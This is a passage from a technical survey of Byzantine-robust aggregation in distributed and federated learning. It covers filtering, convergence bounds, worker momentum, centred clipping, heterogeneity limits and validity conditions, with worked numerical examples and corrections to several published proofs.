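| Bounded variance only | √(f/n) | 0.32 | 0.10 |

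The last row allows for a distribution that occasionally produces extreme values. The server then cannot tell whether a small, distant cluster comes from Byzantine contributors or from honest ones with rare data. Averaging many samples usually makes honest outliers less likely, so this row is often too pessimistic when m is large.

### Too few contributors, too many parameters

To achieve these rates, the filter needs about d(n/f)² vectors for well-behaved data, or dn/f if only the variance is bounded, ignoring logarithmic factors. In distributed learning, each contributor supplies one vector per round, so training a model with a million parameters when a tenth of the contributors are Byzantine would require at least ten million contributors.

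With fewer vectors, chance produces directions of large variance. For 1,000 contributors and 10,000 coordinates of unit variance, the honest vectors have a variance of about 17 in their most variable direction, so the threshold must be at least that high. Liars can then shift the mean by up to about 1.4 without being detected. The sampling noise is already 3.3, however, so the filter remains useful even though its error now depends on the dimension d.

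Estimating the population mean can take more data than estimating the samples' own mean. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) proves that, for normal data, about dn/f vectors are enough to estimate the samples' own mean as accurately as d(n/f)² vectors allow for the population mean. When one worker in a hundred is faulty, that is a hundred times fewer vectors. However, the estimator that achieves this is too slow to compute in practice.

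Diakonikolas and colleagues tested their filter on generated data with 100 to 400 dimensions, with a tenth of the vectors corrupted. They used ten times d(n/f)² vectors, which is at least 100,000. The error of the geometric median grew with the dimension, while the filter's error was almost the same as that of the mean of the uncorrupted vectors. This is good evidence for the theory, but with so many vectors it is weak evidence about training with a few dozen contributors. The thresholds also needed tuning. A direct implementation of the original algorithm often removed no outliers.

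In a related test on genetic data from Europeans, a version of the filter that estimates covariances removed most of the added false points, but also some genuine points from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset had only four people from Turkey, and Diakonikolas and colleagues considered it reasonable for a robust method to treat them as outliers. In federated learning, however, the same behaviour would remove contributors with rare data.

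### Filtering in distributed training

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, put spectral filtering into the training loop. The server averages the received updates in random groups, applies the filter to the group averages, and uses the result for the step. They assume strongly convex losses and gradients with bounded variance in every direction. Leaving out logarithms, the final errors are of order

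- median or trimmed mean: √(fd/(nm) + d²/(nm));
- filtering: √(f/(nm) + d/(nm)).

The second rate matches their lower bound except for one logarithmic factor, which they could not remove. Zhu and colleagues prove that, with one choice of threshold, the filter tolerates any fraction of Byzantine machines below one half, but the noise term is then d²/(nm), as for the median. They did not determine the breakdown point for the threshold that gives the better rate.

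The filter also requires much more computation. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the server's work grows as fnd³, compared with nd for the median. With n = 100 contributors, f = 10 of them Byzantine, and d = 1,000 parameters, that is about 10¹² operations instead of 10⁵. They note that faster algorithms could reduce the work to roughly nd without affecting the rate. The covariance matrix of a million parameters has 10¹² entries, but the server can find its top eigenvector by repeated multiplication with the n vectors, without computing the full matrix.

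The error rate can depend less on d if we also assume a sparse linear model, in which only s of the d parameters are non-zero. According to *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Learning Revisited* (2026), s log d can then replace d in the rate. For 100 non-zero parameters out of a million, s log d is about 1,400.

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning*, try to eliminate the bias by identifying the Byzantine machines in a network that trains without a server. After a warm-up with an existing robust method, each machine computes two gradients from separate halves of a reserved dataset and sends both to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts a robust estimate of the mean from each gradient and takes the inner product of the two differences.

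For an honest machine, the two differences are nearly independent noise, so this score is as likely to be negative as positive. For a machine with different data, both differences point the same way, so the score is large and positive. The number of scores below −r therefore estimates how many honest machines score above r. Each machine uses this estimate to set a cut-off that keeps the honest share of its rejected neighbours near a chosen level, and ignores neighbours that score above it. If this removes all the Byzantine machines and leaves the honest ones connected, training converges at a rate of the same order as it would with no Byzantine machines.

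This does not contradict the lower bound, because Zhang and colleagues assume that each faulty machine's gradient differs from the honest ones by more than the noise. That excludes the small, hard-to-detect corruptions that make the bias unavoidable. They also assume that faulty machines draw data from a fixed false distribution, whereas a fully Byzantine machine could send honest gradients during the single detection phase and false ones afterwards.

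## What the estimate does to training

In training, the server needs the honest mean only as a direction for its next step. That step is meant to lower the honest loss Q(θ), which is the average of the honest contributors' losses. Let Q* be the lowest value of Q, and let g be the gradient of Q at the current model. If contributors send full gradients, g equals the honest mean, and the server steps along R = g + e, where e is the error of the aggregation rule.

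### From one step to many

The standard analysis needs two constants, L and G². The loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance the model moves. The heterogeneity bound G² caps the variance of the honest contributors' gradients at every possible model.

With a learning rate of 1/L, the effect of one round takes three lines to work out:

1. By smoothness, Q changes by at most −⟨g, R⟩/L + ‖R‖²/(2L).
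2. Substituting g + e for R turns this into (‖e‖² − ‖g‖²)/(2L).
3. If the rule has robustness coefficient κ, then ‖e‖² is at most κG².

The honest loss therefore falls in every round in which the honest gradient is longer than the error. Over T rounds it cannot fall by more than the initial gap, Q(θ₀) − Q*. Adding up the rounds gives

average of ‖g‖² ≤ κG² + 2L(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/T.

With ten contributors, two of them Byzantine, the trimmed mean has a proven κ of 2.67. If L is 1 and the initial gap is 100, the second term falls from 2 after 100 rounds to 0.02 after 10,000, while the first term stays at 2.67G².

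Allouah and colleagues state their theorem for a single model θ̂, the one from the round with the shortest aggregate R:

‖∇Q(θ̂)‖² ≤ 4κG² + 4L(Q(θ₀) − Q*)/T.

The last step of their proof has a gap, because it treats the shortest aggregate as the honest gradient in that round, and the two can differ by √κ·G. Allowing for the difference raises the first constant from 4 to 9 as T grows.

The larger constant is sometimes necessary. Suppose the only two contributors are honest and have the losses ½(θ − 1)² and ½(θ + 1)². The honest gradient is θ, and L and G² are both 1. A contrived rule with κ = 1 subtracts one standard deviation from any mean above two standard deviations, and otherwise moves the mean one standard deviation further from zero. Starting from θ = 2.9, the first aggregate is 1.9 and the model moves to 1. After that, the aggregates alternate between 2 and −2, and the model between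 1 and −1, forever. The server returns 2.9, where the squared gradient is 8.41. The theorem's limit is already below that after four rounds, at 8.2.

A simple fix is for the server to return the model from a randomly chosen round. Its expected squared gradient is then the average above, with constants of 1 and 2 instead of 4 and 4. Allouah and colleagues do this in the version of their method for noisy gradients.

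A small gradient does not guarantee that the loss is near its minimum, since the model may have stopped at a saddle point. If the honest loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards at a rate of at least μ everywhere, then it is at most ‖g‖²/(2μ) above its minimum, where g is its gradient.

### Seven contributors in training

The seven numbers from earlier can define a training problem. The five honest contributors have losses ½(θ − a)² for a = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their gradients are θ − a, which average to the honest gradient θ − 3, so the best model is θ = 3. The constants are L = 1 and G² = 2. The two liars send the gradient θ − 6, as though their number were 6.

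If the server uses the median, the aggregate is θ − 4 for every model θ, so one step with learning rate 1 moves the model to 4 from any starting point. At 4, the server receives the gradients 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −2. Their median is zero, so training stops, and the server would receive the same gradients in every later round.

The honest gradient at the final model is 1, and its square equals the median's worst ratio on this list, 0.5, times the honest variance, 2. The term κG² therefore gives the exact damage if κ is the ratio that actually occurs. But the proven κ for the median when two of seven workers are Byzantine is 11.1, which guarantees only that the squared gradient is below about 22.

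### The part that no method can remove

Allouah and colleagues prove that an algorithm cannot remove the error by trying to learn, over thousands of rounds, which workers are Byzantine. Their proof adapts an argument of Karimireddy and colleagues.

Suppose eight of ten contributors report the loss ½θ² and two report ½(θ − z)². If the two are lying, the best model is 0. If they are honest and two of the other eight are lying, the best model is z/4. The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer. Its best choice is the halfway point, z/8, where the squared honest gradient is z²/64 in either case. The honest variance is 0 in the first case and 3z²/16 in the second. If G² is the larger of these variances, the squared honest gradient is G²/12.

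In general, every algorithm must allow a squared gradient of at least

¼ · f/(n − 2f) · G²,

which is of order (f/n)G² when liars are few. The liars in this argument only swap their data for data that an honest contributor could have had, so their record over many rounds looks as good as anyone's.

Rules whose κ falls in proportion to f/n, such as the trimmed mean or a median after nearest-neighbour mixing, match this lower bound up to a constant factor. With two Byzantine workers out of ten, even the smallest possible κ, 0.33, gives a guarantee four times the lower bound. A plain median's guarantee is much further from the bound when Byzantine workers are rare, because its κ never drops below 1/3.

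With identical honest data, G is zero and gradient descent with any finite κ eventually reaches a stationary point of the honest loss.

### Small shifts that add up

Most training uses random batches, so noise also makes honest vectors differ. Let σ² be the variance of one contributor's gradient around its own full gradient. The rule's squared error can then be of order κ(σ² + G²).

An attacker can exploit the noise with shifts too small to stand out. The best-known attack of this kind is "a little is enough", which Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg introduced in 2019. Suppose that, in a single coordinate, 20 honest contributors send the true gradient plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, and five liars all send the true gradient plus 1. In a typical round, about three honest values are higher than the liars' value, so it doesn't look unusual. The median of all 25 values is still about 0.3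 too high on average.

In a single round, the median's random error is also about 0.3, so the shift is hard to notice. Random errors partly cancel over time, but the shift does not. Over 10,000 rounds, the random errors add up to about 0.3 × √10,000 = 30 and the shifts to about 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000.

If the loss curves upwards, the model drifts away from the minimum until the honest gradient is large enough to cancel the shift in the estimate, and training settles there. On a flat part of the loss, that point can be far from the minimum. A smaller learning rate reduces the random variation around the final model but doesn't change the shift in the estimate. Larger batches reduce this shift because they reduce the noise that hides false gradients, but they need more computation.

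Within one round, the server can do little about such a lie. Over 100 rounds, an honest contributor's noise averages about 0.1, while a liar who sends +1 every round still averages 1. A method that tracks who sent what can use this difference. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* cites Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), who showed that a method that ignores senders' identities cannot get its error below the order of (f/n)σ², however long it runs.

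### Momentum at the contributors

The simplest way to use history is to have each contributor average its own gradients before sending them. In round t, contributor i sends

mᵢ,ₜ = β·mᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)·gᵢ,ₜ,

where gᵢ,ₜ is its newest noisy gradient and β lies between 0 and 1. This running average is its momentum. If the model hardly moves, averaging multiplies the standard deviation of the noise by √((1 − β)/(1 + β)), which is 0.23 for β = 0.9 and 0.07 for β = 0.99.

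Honest vectors then lie much closer together, so it is harder for the liars to pass off false vectors as noisy honest ones. In the example with 25 contributors, the median shifts by about 0.02 with β = 0.99, down from about 0.3, wherever the liars place their values on that side.

The averaging has to happen before the robust rule is applied, because averaging the rule's outputs doesn't remove an error they all share. If every output is 0.3 too high, their average is also 0.3 too high. Many training programs nevertheless apply momentum on the server, after aggregation.

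Momentum includes gradients computed on earlier versions of the model. With β = 0.99, their weighted average age is 99 rounds. Farhadkhani and colleagues analyze two distances. The distance from each honest worker's momentum to the honest average shrinks as β grows, while the distance from that average to the true gradient increases. They control both by setting β = √(1 − 24γL), where γ is the learning rate, and by choosing γ of order 1/√T, so that the model moves slowly enough for old gradients to remain useful.

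For honest contributors with the same data distribution, they prove that the expected squared gradient falls below any chosen level after enough rounds, for any f below n/2. The remaining error is of order

σ·√((1/(n − f) + λ²(n − f))/T),

where λ is the rule's error limit as a multiple of the honest diameter. For minimum-diameter averaging with very few liars, this is the usual σ/√(nT) of training without liars, so extra contributors speed up training. For Krum and the medians, their bound gets worse as n grows, because λ does not shrink when liars become rare.

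Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested the idea on image classification, in 1,512 settings with five runs each. On CIFAR-10, with 25 contributors of whom five were Byzantine, the "little" attack could badly damage training that used robust rules without momentum. With momentum at β = 0.99, the same rules came close to the accuracy of attack-free training under all four attacks. A rule that discards the longest vectors has no guarantee of this kind, and it did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum.

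Momentum removes noise but not differences between workers' data. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah et al.) extends the analysis to heterogeneous data and finds that the noise term still vanishes as 1/√T, but a term of 36κG² remains. The factor of 36 comes from the proof technique.

### Centred clipping

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi combined worker momentum with centred clipping, a rule that also uses history on the server. The server starts from a reference vector v, usually the previous round's output. As in the Huber rule described earlier, it shortens any difference from v that is longer than a threshold τ to length τ, then moves v by the average difference. Each Byzantine worker can contribute at most τ/n to the output, so five among 25 workers can contribute at most τ/5 in total.

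The cap alone does not stop a small, steady shift. The server does not cut a faulty vector that is within τ of v, and τ has to be about as large as the spread of the honest vectors, or the server would cut those too. Momentum makes the cap useful because it brings honest vectors closer together and makes them change slowly from round to round, so v is a good reference and τ can be small.

The threshold is the weak point of centred clipping. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that the server needs to know the noise level in advance, and that the original guarantee holds only when fewer than 1/9.7 (about 10 per cent) of workers are Byzantine. In their tests, β = 0.99 clearly reduced the damage that the "little" attack did to centred clipping, but made the rule perform much worse when Byzantine workers trained on wrong labels. With β = 0.9, the rule could perform well.

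Clipping also helps when only some contributors take part in each round. A random selection can consist mostly of liars, and then no rule that uses only that round's vectors can be safe. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) proves that clipping the differences between successive gradients gives robustness in this setting. This probably works because, when the loss is L-smooth, an honest gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model has moved, so the server can clip larger changes without affecting honest contributors.

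### When honest losses curve differently

The theorems so far require a single limit G² on the variance of the honest gradients at every possible model. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows with two data points that even simple regression breaks this condition. Suppose a model predicts y as θx, with loss ½(θx − y)². One honest contributor has the point x = 1, y = 0, and the other has x = 0, y = 1. Their gradients are θ and 0, so the variance is θ²/4. This grows without limit as θ grows, so no finite G² exists and the earlier guarantee does not apply.

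The seven-number problem avoided this because all its losses have the same curvature, so the gradients stay the same distance apart at every model. Losses on real datasets rarely all have the same curvature.

A weaker condition lets the variance grow with the honest gradient:

honest variance at θ ≤ G² + B²‖∇Q(θ)‖².

The two-point regression satisfies it with G = 0 and B = 1, since the honest gradient is θ/2. For regression in general, Allouah and colleagues show that B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 is large enough, where L_max is the largest smoothness constant among the honest contributors' losses and μ is a lower bound on the curvature of the honest loss.

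The new term changes the third line of the earlier calculation. The squared error is now at most κG² + κB²‖g‖², so part of it grows with the gradient. If κB² is 1 or more, the error can be as long as the gradient however far the model is from its goal, and the proof no longer guarantees any progress. If κB² is below 1, the average squared gradient settles at no more than

κG²/(1 − κB²).

With the smallest possible κ, which is f/(n − 2f), the condition κB² < 1 becomes

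f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Allouah and colleagues prove that this limit applies to every algorithm, not only gradient descent. Their proof uses quadratic losses of different steepness, and an extreme case shows where the fraction comes from. Suppose that six of ten contributors have constant losses, so every model is equally good for them. Of the other four, two have the loss ½θ², two have the loss ½(θ − c)², and one of these pairs is lying.

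The honest majority of eight doesn't help, because six of them have zero gradients. That leaves two honest workers and two liars with symmetric evidence, so the server can't tell which pair is honest. Any answer is at least c/2 from the best model in one of the two cases, and the liars can make c arbitrarily large. Since the honest gradients are six zeros and two equal vectors, their variance is three times the square of their mean, and B² = 3. The formula then gives a limit of 1/5, which equals the share of liars here.

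The table compares this limit with what the theory guarantees for the smallest-variance rule, whose κ is exactly 4f/(n − 2f).

| B² | No method works from this share of liars | Guarantee for the smallest-variance rule ends at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/14 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 1/34 |

The familiar limit of one half therefore applies only if honest contributors' gradients differ by a bounded amount. For a regression in which L_max is ten times μ, the general formula gives B² = 19 and a limit of 1/21, less than 5 per cent. The true B may be smaller, so such a regression does not necessarily fail at 5 per cent.

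In an experiment on handwritten digits, Allouah and colleagues gave each of ten honest contributors images of a single digit and added between one and nine liars who reversed their gradients. They combined nearest-neighbour mixing with each of four rules. All four consistently failed once liars made up more than a quarter of the contributors, which is where the limit would be for B² = 2. This supports the theory that heterogeneity lowers the breakdown point, but it doesn't show that a better rule would also fail, since the experiment tested only four rules under one attack.

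The weaker condition also explains successes that the older theory could not. In one regression, seven honest contributors held one data point each, and three other contributors were liars. Robust gradient descent worked under four attacks, even though no finite G² exists for this problem. In a larger test with 20 honest contributors, the predicted error followed the shape of the measured error but was far too high. When more than a quarter of the contributors were liars, it exceeded the loss of the untrained model.

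Byzantine workers may also slow training. For strongly convex losses, the number of rounds in the bound grows in proportion to 1/(1 − κB²), so it is ten times as large at κB² = 0.9 as with no Byzantine workers. Allouah and colleagues saw some slowing in their experiments but leave open whether it is unavoidable for every method.

### Noise and heterogeneity together

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* combines noisy gradients with this weaker condition. Leaving out constants, the squared gradient settles at

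- without momentum: κ(σ² + G²)/(1 − κB²);
- with worker momentum: κG²/(1 − κB²).

Both versions approach these levels at a rate of 1/√T. If the honest loss satisfies a condition slightly weaker than strong convexity, the rate measured by the loss is 1/T. In this analysis, momentum therefore lowers the final error but does not make training faster.

The paper also shows that the bounds are tight, by constructing a rule that errs by the full amount κ allows, in a consistent direction, in every round. The model comes to rest where the honest gradient exactly balances the error, which means

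‖g‖² = κ(G² + B²‖g‖²).

Solving for ‖g‖² gives κG²/(1 − κB²). With κ = 1/3, this equals 0.33G² for B² = 0, G² for B² = 2 and 10G² for B² = 2.9. At B² = 3 there is no solution, and training does not converge.

This lower bound is about what κ alone can guarantee. When B is zero, a rule with κ = 4 could leave an error of 4G². The geometric median has a proven κ of about 4 when Byzantine workers are rare, but the bound does not show that its error is that large. The previous section's limit is weaker but applies to every rule. The two bounds agree when κ is as small as possible.

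Experiments with 17 contributors separated the two sources of error, which are differences between contributors' data and noise from small batches. In two of the tests no contributor lied, so any gap between the robust rules and the average of the honest vectors came from the rules themselves. With very different data but batches of 64 images, the robust rules did clearly worse than that average, and momentum made almost no difference. With similar data and batches of one image, they did much worse than the average without momentum and about as well with it. When four contributors lied and both sources of error were large, momentum helped under all three attacks, but part of the gap remained.

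### Liars as inexact gradients

These calculations don't depend on liars having caused the error. Gaucher and colleagues make this explicit by showing that a robust rule turns the contributors into a source of inexact gradients, with a squared error of at most κG² + κB²‖g‖². The first term is an absolute error and the second a relative one. Optimisation researchers have studied such sources for years, for reasons unrelated to security, and their results apply here directly.

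For ordinary gradient descent, a known theorem immediately gives a final error of the best possible order. Gaucher and colleagues find this somewhat surprising, because the reduction keeps only the size of the error and discards everything else about the problem, including who sent which vector. Losing that information is harmless with full gradients, but the senders' identities matter when gradients are noisy, as described above.

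The approach is more useful for accelerated methods, which combine the current step with earlier ones to reduce the number of rounds. For a strongly convex loss, the number of rounds is proportional to L/μ for gradient descent but only √(L/μ) for accelerated methods. If L/μ is 100, acceleration cuts the number of rounds tenfold, ignoring constants. Each round requires a full exchange of vectors, so communication falls by the same factor.

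Acceleration can also amplify errors. Some accelerated methods avoid multiplying the final error by √(L/μ), although an older lower bound suggested this was inevitable. Gaucher and colleagues give an accelerated method whose final error is of the same order as gradient descent's, provided that the relative error κB² is at most of order √(μ/L). Earlier analyses that allowed this type of relative error required it to be below μ/L. For L/μ = 100, this raises the limit on κB² from about 0.01 to about 0.1.

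That condition is still stricter than the one for gradient descent, which is κB² < 1. In the worst case, B² can be as large as L/μ. Gradient descent in this example then tolerates a share of Byzantine workers of order 1/100, and the accelerated method tolerates a share of order 1/1,000.

A server with some data of its own can instead use the loss on those data as a rough model of the honest loss, and ask contributors only for the correction. The number of rounds then depends on Δ/μ, where Δ measures how much the curvature of the two losses differs. If the server has m samples from the same distribution as the contributors, this can reduce the number of rounds by a factor of up to about √m. The server also has to solve a small optimisation problem in every round.

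Gaucher and colleagues compared these methods on handwritten digits. Plain gradient descent was much slower than the others. As the theory predicts, the accelerated methods tolerated fewer Byzantine workers than gradient descent, while the unaccelerated method that used the server's own model of the loss was about as robust as gradient descent.

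## Where the output is allowed to lie

The bounds so far limit how far an aggregation rule's output can be from the honest mean. Researchers who study how machines agree on a common value usually impose a validity condition instead, which requires the output to lie in a region that the honest vectors determine.

### Four conditions

Cambus and Melnyk (2023), in *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols*, compare four conditions, each stricter than the one before:

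- Weak validity: if all n contributors are honest and send the same vector, the output is that vector.
- Strong validity: if all the honest contributors send the same vector, the output is that vector, whatever the liars send.
- Box validity: the output lies in the smallest box that contains the honest vectors and has its sides parallel to the axes.
- Convex validity: the output lies in the convex hull of the honest vectors, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights.

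Suppose there are two parameters and the honest vectors are (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their convex hull is the triangle with those corners, and their box, the smallest axis-aligned rectangle that contains them, is a square. The point (3, 3) is in the square but outside the triangle, so it satisfies box validity but not convex validity. If all the honest vectors are equal, the hull and the box both shrink to that single point, so box validity implies strong validity.

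A method that treats each coordinate separately can output a point outside the convex hull, as we saw earlier with the coordinate-wise median. This matters when the vectors have to satisfy a constraint. *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs* (Vaidya and Garg, 2013) gives an example in which three honest machines hold the probability vectors (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). Such a method may output (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), whose entries add up to 1/2 rather than 1.

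A rule with a finite κ satisfies strong validity, because it must return a vector whenever n − f contributors all send that vector, but it may violate box validity. Suppose six honest contributors send (0, 0), two send (1, 0), and two liars send (0, 0.999). MDA then averages the liars' vectors with the six zero vectors and returns about (0, 0.25), although every honest contributor sent 0 in the second coordinate.

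Validity does not require averaging, because a rule that always returned one honest contributor's vector would satisfy all four conditions.

### The safe area

The server cannot identify the honest vectors, so any group of n − f vectors could be the honest one. To guarantee convex validity, the output must lie in the convex hull of every such group. The intersection of these hulls is called the safe area. For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 6 with f = 2, the safe area is the interval from 3 to 5.

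With more than one parameter, the safe area can be empty. Suppose three contributors, one of whom is lying, send the corners of a triangle. Any two of them could be the honest ones, so a point in the safe area would have to lie on all three sides of the triangle, and no point does.

Vaidya and Garg extend this example to d dimensions. Of d + 1 contributors, d each send a different unit vector, with a 1 in one coordinate and 0 elsewhere, and the last sends the zero vector. Leaving out the i-th unit vector gives a hull where coordinate i is always 0, so the only point these d hulls share is the zero vector. The hull of the unit vectors alone does not contain it, so no point lies in all d + 1 hulls. Giving each vector to f contributors instead of one extends the example to f liars among (d + 1)f contributors.

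With n = (d + 1)f + 1 contributors, some point is guaranteed to lie in the convex hull of every set of n − f vectors. By Tverberg's theorem, the n vectors can be split into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls share a point. Leaving out f vectors can break up at most f of these groups, so the remaining n − f vectors include a complete group, and their hull contains the shared point.

Convex validity therefore requires n > (d + 1)f. A model with a million parameters and one Byzantine contributor would need at least 1,000,002 contributors in total, which rules out convex validity for neural networks. *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls* (Melnyk, 2026) speeds up convergence among machines without a server but keeps the same requirement.

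Box validity avoids the problem because the server can handle each coordinate separately. For each one, it drops the f smallest and f largest values, and the output must lie in the range that remains. This range always exists if fewer than half the contributors are Byzantine. Together, these ranges form the trimmed box.

### Discounting the unavoidable error

Cambus and Melnyk also wanted to measure closeness to the honest mean without blaming a rule for uncertainty that no rule could remove. They consider the candidate averages, meaning the averages of all groups of n − f received vectors. Any of these could be the honest mean. The covering ball is the smallest ball that contains them all, and r is its radius. The approximation ratio is

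(distance from the output to the honest mean) / r,

and a rule's ratio is the largest value that can occur on any list.

The server's safest choice is the centre of the ball, which is at most r from every candidate. An honest contributor with very unusual data looks like a Byzantine one, so the ball is large and the ratio allows a large error. The ball is small when all the vectors are similar, and the rule must then be accurate.

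The table applies this to the seven numbers, where the honest contributors send 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The candidate averages range from 3 to 4.8 if both liars send 6, and from 3 to 42.4 if both send 100.

| Rule | Output if liars send 6 | Ratio | Output if liars send 100 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre of covering ball | 3.9 | 1 | 22.7 | 1 |
| Plain mean | 3.86 | 0.95 | 30.7 | 1.41 |
| Median | 4 | 1.11 | 4 | 0.05 |
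| MDA | 4.8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The centre of the covering ball has the best possible worst-case ratio, 1, yet it is 22.7 when the honest mean is 3. The Byzantine nodes enlarged the ball, and because the ratio measures error relative to the ball's size, it does not penalise the resulting error. Cambus and Melnyk point out that the centre satisfies only weak validity, so Byzantine nodes can move it almost anywhere.

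Even the plain mean has a low approximation ratio. Let D be the distance from the honest mean to the average of the f liars' vectors. The plain mean is fD/n from the honest mean. If we replace f honest vectors with the liars' vectors and average the resulting means over all choices of which f to replace, we get a point fD/(n − f) from the honest mean. This point is also in the ball, so that distance is at most 2r, and the plain mean's ratio is at most 2(n − f)/n. With ten contributors, including two liars, this bound is 1.6. A low approximation ratio therefore doesn't protect against liars by itself and needs to be combined with a validity condition.

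### What each condition costs

*Centroid Approximation for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) gives the best approximation ratio under each validity condition for training with a server. Under weak validity the best ratio is 1, achieved by outputting the centre of the covering ball.

Under strong validity, the best possible ratio is 2. MDA achieves this because its output is one of the candidate averages. The lower bound comes from the list of n − f zeros and f ones. Strong validity forces the output to be 0, but the honest mean could be f/(n − f), which is the full diameter of the ball away. Since a finite κ implies strong validity, no rule with a finite κ can have a ratio below 2.

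Under convex validity the ratio is much larger, at 2d. Suppose d = 2 and three honest contributors send (0, 0), (9, 0) and (9, 0.1), while a Byzantine contributor also sends (0, 0). Leaving out (9, 0) gives the segment from the origin to (9, 0.1), and leaving out (9, 0.1) gives the segment from the origin to (9, 0). These segments meet only at the origin, so the server must output (0, 0), which is about 6 away from the honest mean. The candidate averages lie between about 3 and 6 along the first axis, so r is 1.5 and the ratio is 4.

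To prove a matching upper bound, Cambus and colleagues choose the point of the safe area closest to the centre of the covering ball. The last line of their proof gives 2d + 1, but correcting two slips gives exactly 2d. They count f vectors that they have already removed, and they measure the distance to the centre of the ball although the honest mean may be on the far side.

### The box algorithm

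Cambus and Melnyk designed the box algorithm to combine box validity with a reasonable ratio. With a server, it works as follows:

1. In each coordinate, sort the received values, drop the f smallest and f largest, and record the range of the rest. This gives the trimmed box.
2. In each coordinate, average the n − f smallest values, then average the n − f largest. The interval between the two averages is one side of the centroid box, the smallest box that contains every candidate average.
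3. Find the region where the two boxes overlap.
4. Output its midpoint.

If only m vectors arrive, at most m − (n − f) of them are false, so the server drops that many from each end instead of f. The boxes always overlap because the trimmed mean lies in both. The algorithm needs little more than sorting, whereas MDA has to search through groups of vectors.

On the seven numbers, the trimmed box runs from 3 to 5 whether the Byzantine nodes send 6 or 100. If they send 6, the centroid box runs from 3 to 4.8, which lies inside the trimmed box, and the output is its midpoint, 3.9. If they send 100, the centroid box runs from 3 to 42.4, so the two boxes overlap from 3 to 5 and the output is 4. The centroid box keeps the output near the candidate averages, and the trimmed box limits how far the Byzantine nodes can move it.

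The output and the honest mean both lie in the centroid box. Each side of the box is at most 2r long, so its diagonal is at most 2r√d. The two points are therefore at most 2r√d apart, and the ratio is at most 2√d. The trimmed mean has the same guarantee.

For a million parameters, 2√d is 2,000. The 2025 analysis improved the bound to 2√min(n, d), which is 6.3 for ten contributors however large the model is. A comparison of variances shows why n can replace d:

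1. Let W be the average squared distance of all n vectors from their mean. The candidate averages have an average squared distance of fW/((n − 1)(n − f)) from the same point. This is at most r², because they all lie in the covering ball.
2. Each side of the centroid box is the sum of the f largest values minus the sum of the f smallest, divided by n − f. The squared sides therefore add up to at most 2fnW/(n − f)².
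3. Combining the two limits the diagonal to r√(2n(n − 1)/(n − f)), which is less than 2r√n when f is below n/2.

For ten contributors, two of them liars, this calculation gives 4.7.

The 2025 paper gives inconsistent lower bounds for box validity. For ten contributors, two liars and a large model, the formula in the abstract gives 4, the one in the introduction gives 2, and the lemma gives 1.41. The value can be calculated from the construction behind the lemma. The eight honest contributors form four pairs, each pair sends a different unit vector, and the liars send zero. Every coordinate contains at most two non-zero values, so trimming leaves only 0 and the server must output the zero vector. The honest mean has length 0.5 and r is 0.217, so the ratio is 2.31.

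In general, the construction gives K/√(K − 1), where K is the smaller of d and the whole-number part of (n − f)/f, if K is at least 2. This supports the introduction's version, min(√((n − f)/f), √d). The abstract's version lacks a square root and contradicts the paper's upper bound. With one liar among 1,000 contributors and a million parameters, the abstract's version would require a ratio of at least 999, but the upper bound is 63.

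The paper also claims that box validity by itself guarantees a bounded ratio. This cannot be right, because the paper shows that convex validity, which implies box validity, does not guarantee one. The proof correctly shows that each side of the centroid box is at least f/(n − f) times the matching side of the trimmed box, but then applies the inequality the wrong way round. Applied correctly, the inequality gives a bound of 2√d · n/f when all n contributors report, and no bound when liars stay silent.

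In the earlier example, 40 per cent of contributors use a word and one contributor among 1,000 lies. The median is 0, which satisfies box validity, but the honest mean is 0.399 and r is 0.0005, so the ratio is 798. The printed proof would limit this ratio to about 2, and the corrected proof would limit it to 2,000.

*Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) adapts the box algorithm to a different target, the geometric median of the honest vectors. Step 2 now uses the geometric median of every group of n − f vectors, and the other steps stay the same. The ratio is again at most 2√d, but it is measured against the honest geometric median and a ball around the candidate medians. The server has to go through all the groups because geometric medians, unlike averages, can't be worked out one coordinate at a time.

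A simpler variant outputs the geometric median of the most compact group. Its ratio is at most 2 in a single round, for the same reason that MDA's is. However, machines that repeat it without a server may never converge.

### Where the two yardsticks disagree

Allouah and colleagues proved that Krum has a finite κ, but Cambus and colleagues proved that its approximation ratio is unbounded. In their example, the Byzantine machines send nothing. The server receives exactly n − f vectors, so there is only one candidate and r is zero. Krum returns one of the received vectors, which is generally not the target, so its error is nonzero and dividing it by r gives an infinite ratio.

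Their proof uses the geometric median as the target, but it also works for the mean. It does require that some contributors send nothing. If all n contributors report, or the server enters a zero vector for each missing one, then swapping one vector for another moves a candidate average by 1/(n − f) times the distance between them. The radius r is then at least 1/(2(n − f)) times the largest distance between received vectors, and Krum's error is at most that largest distance. Krum's ratio for the mean is therefore at most 2(n − f), or 16 for ten contributors of which two are Byzantine.

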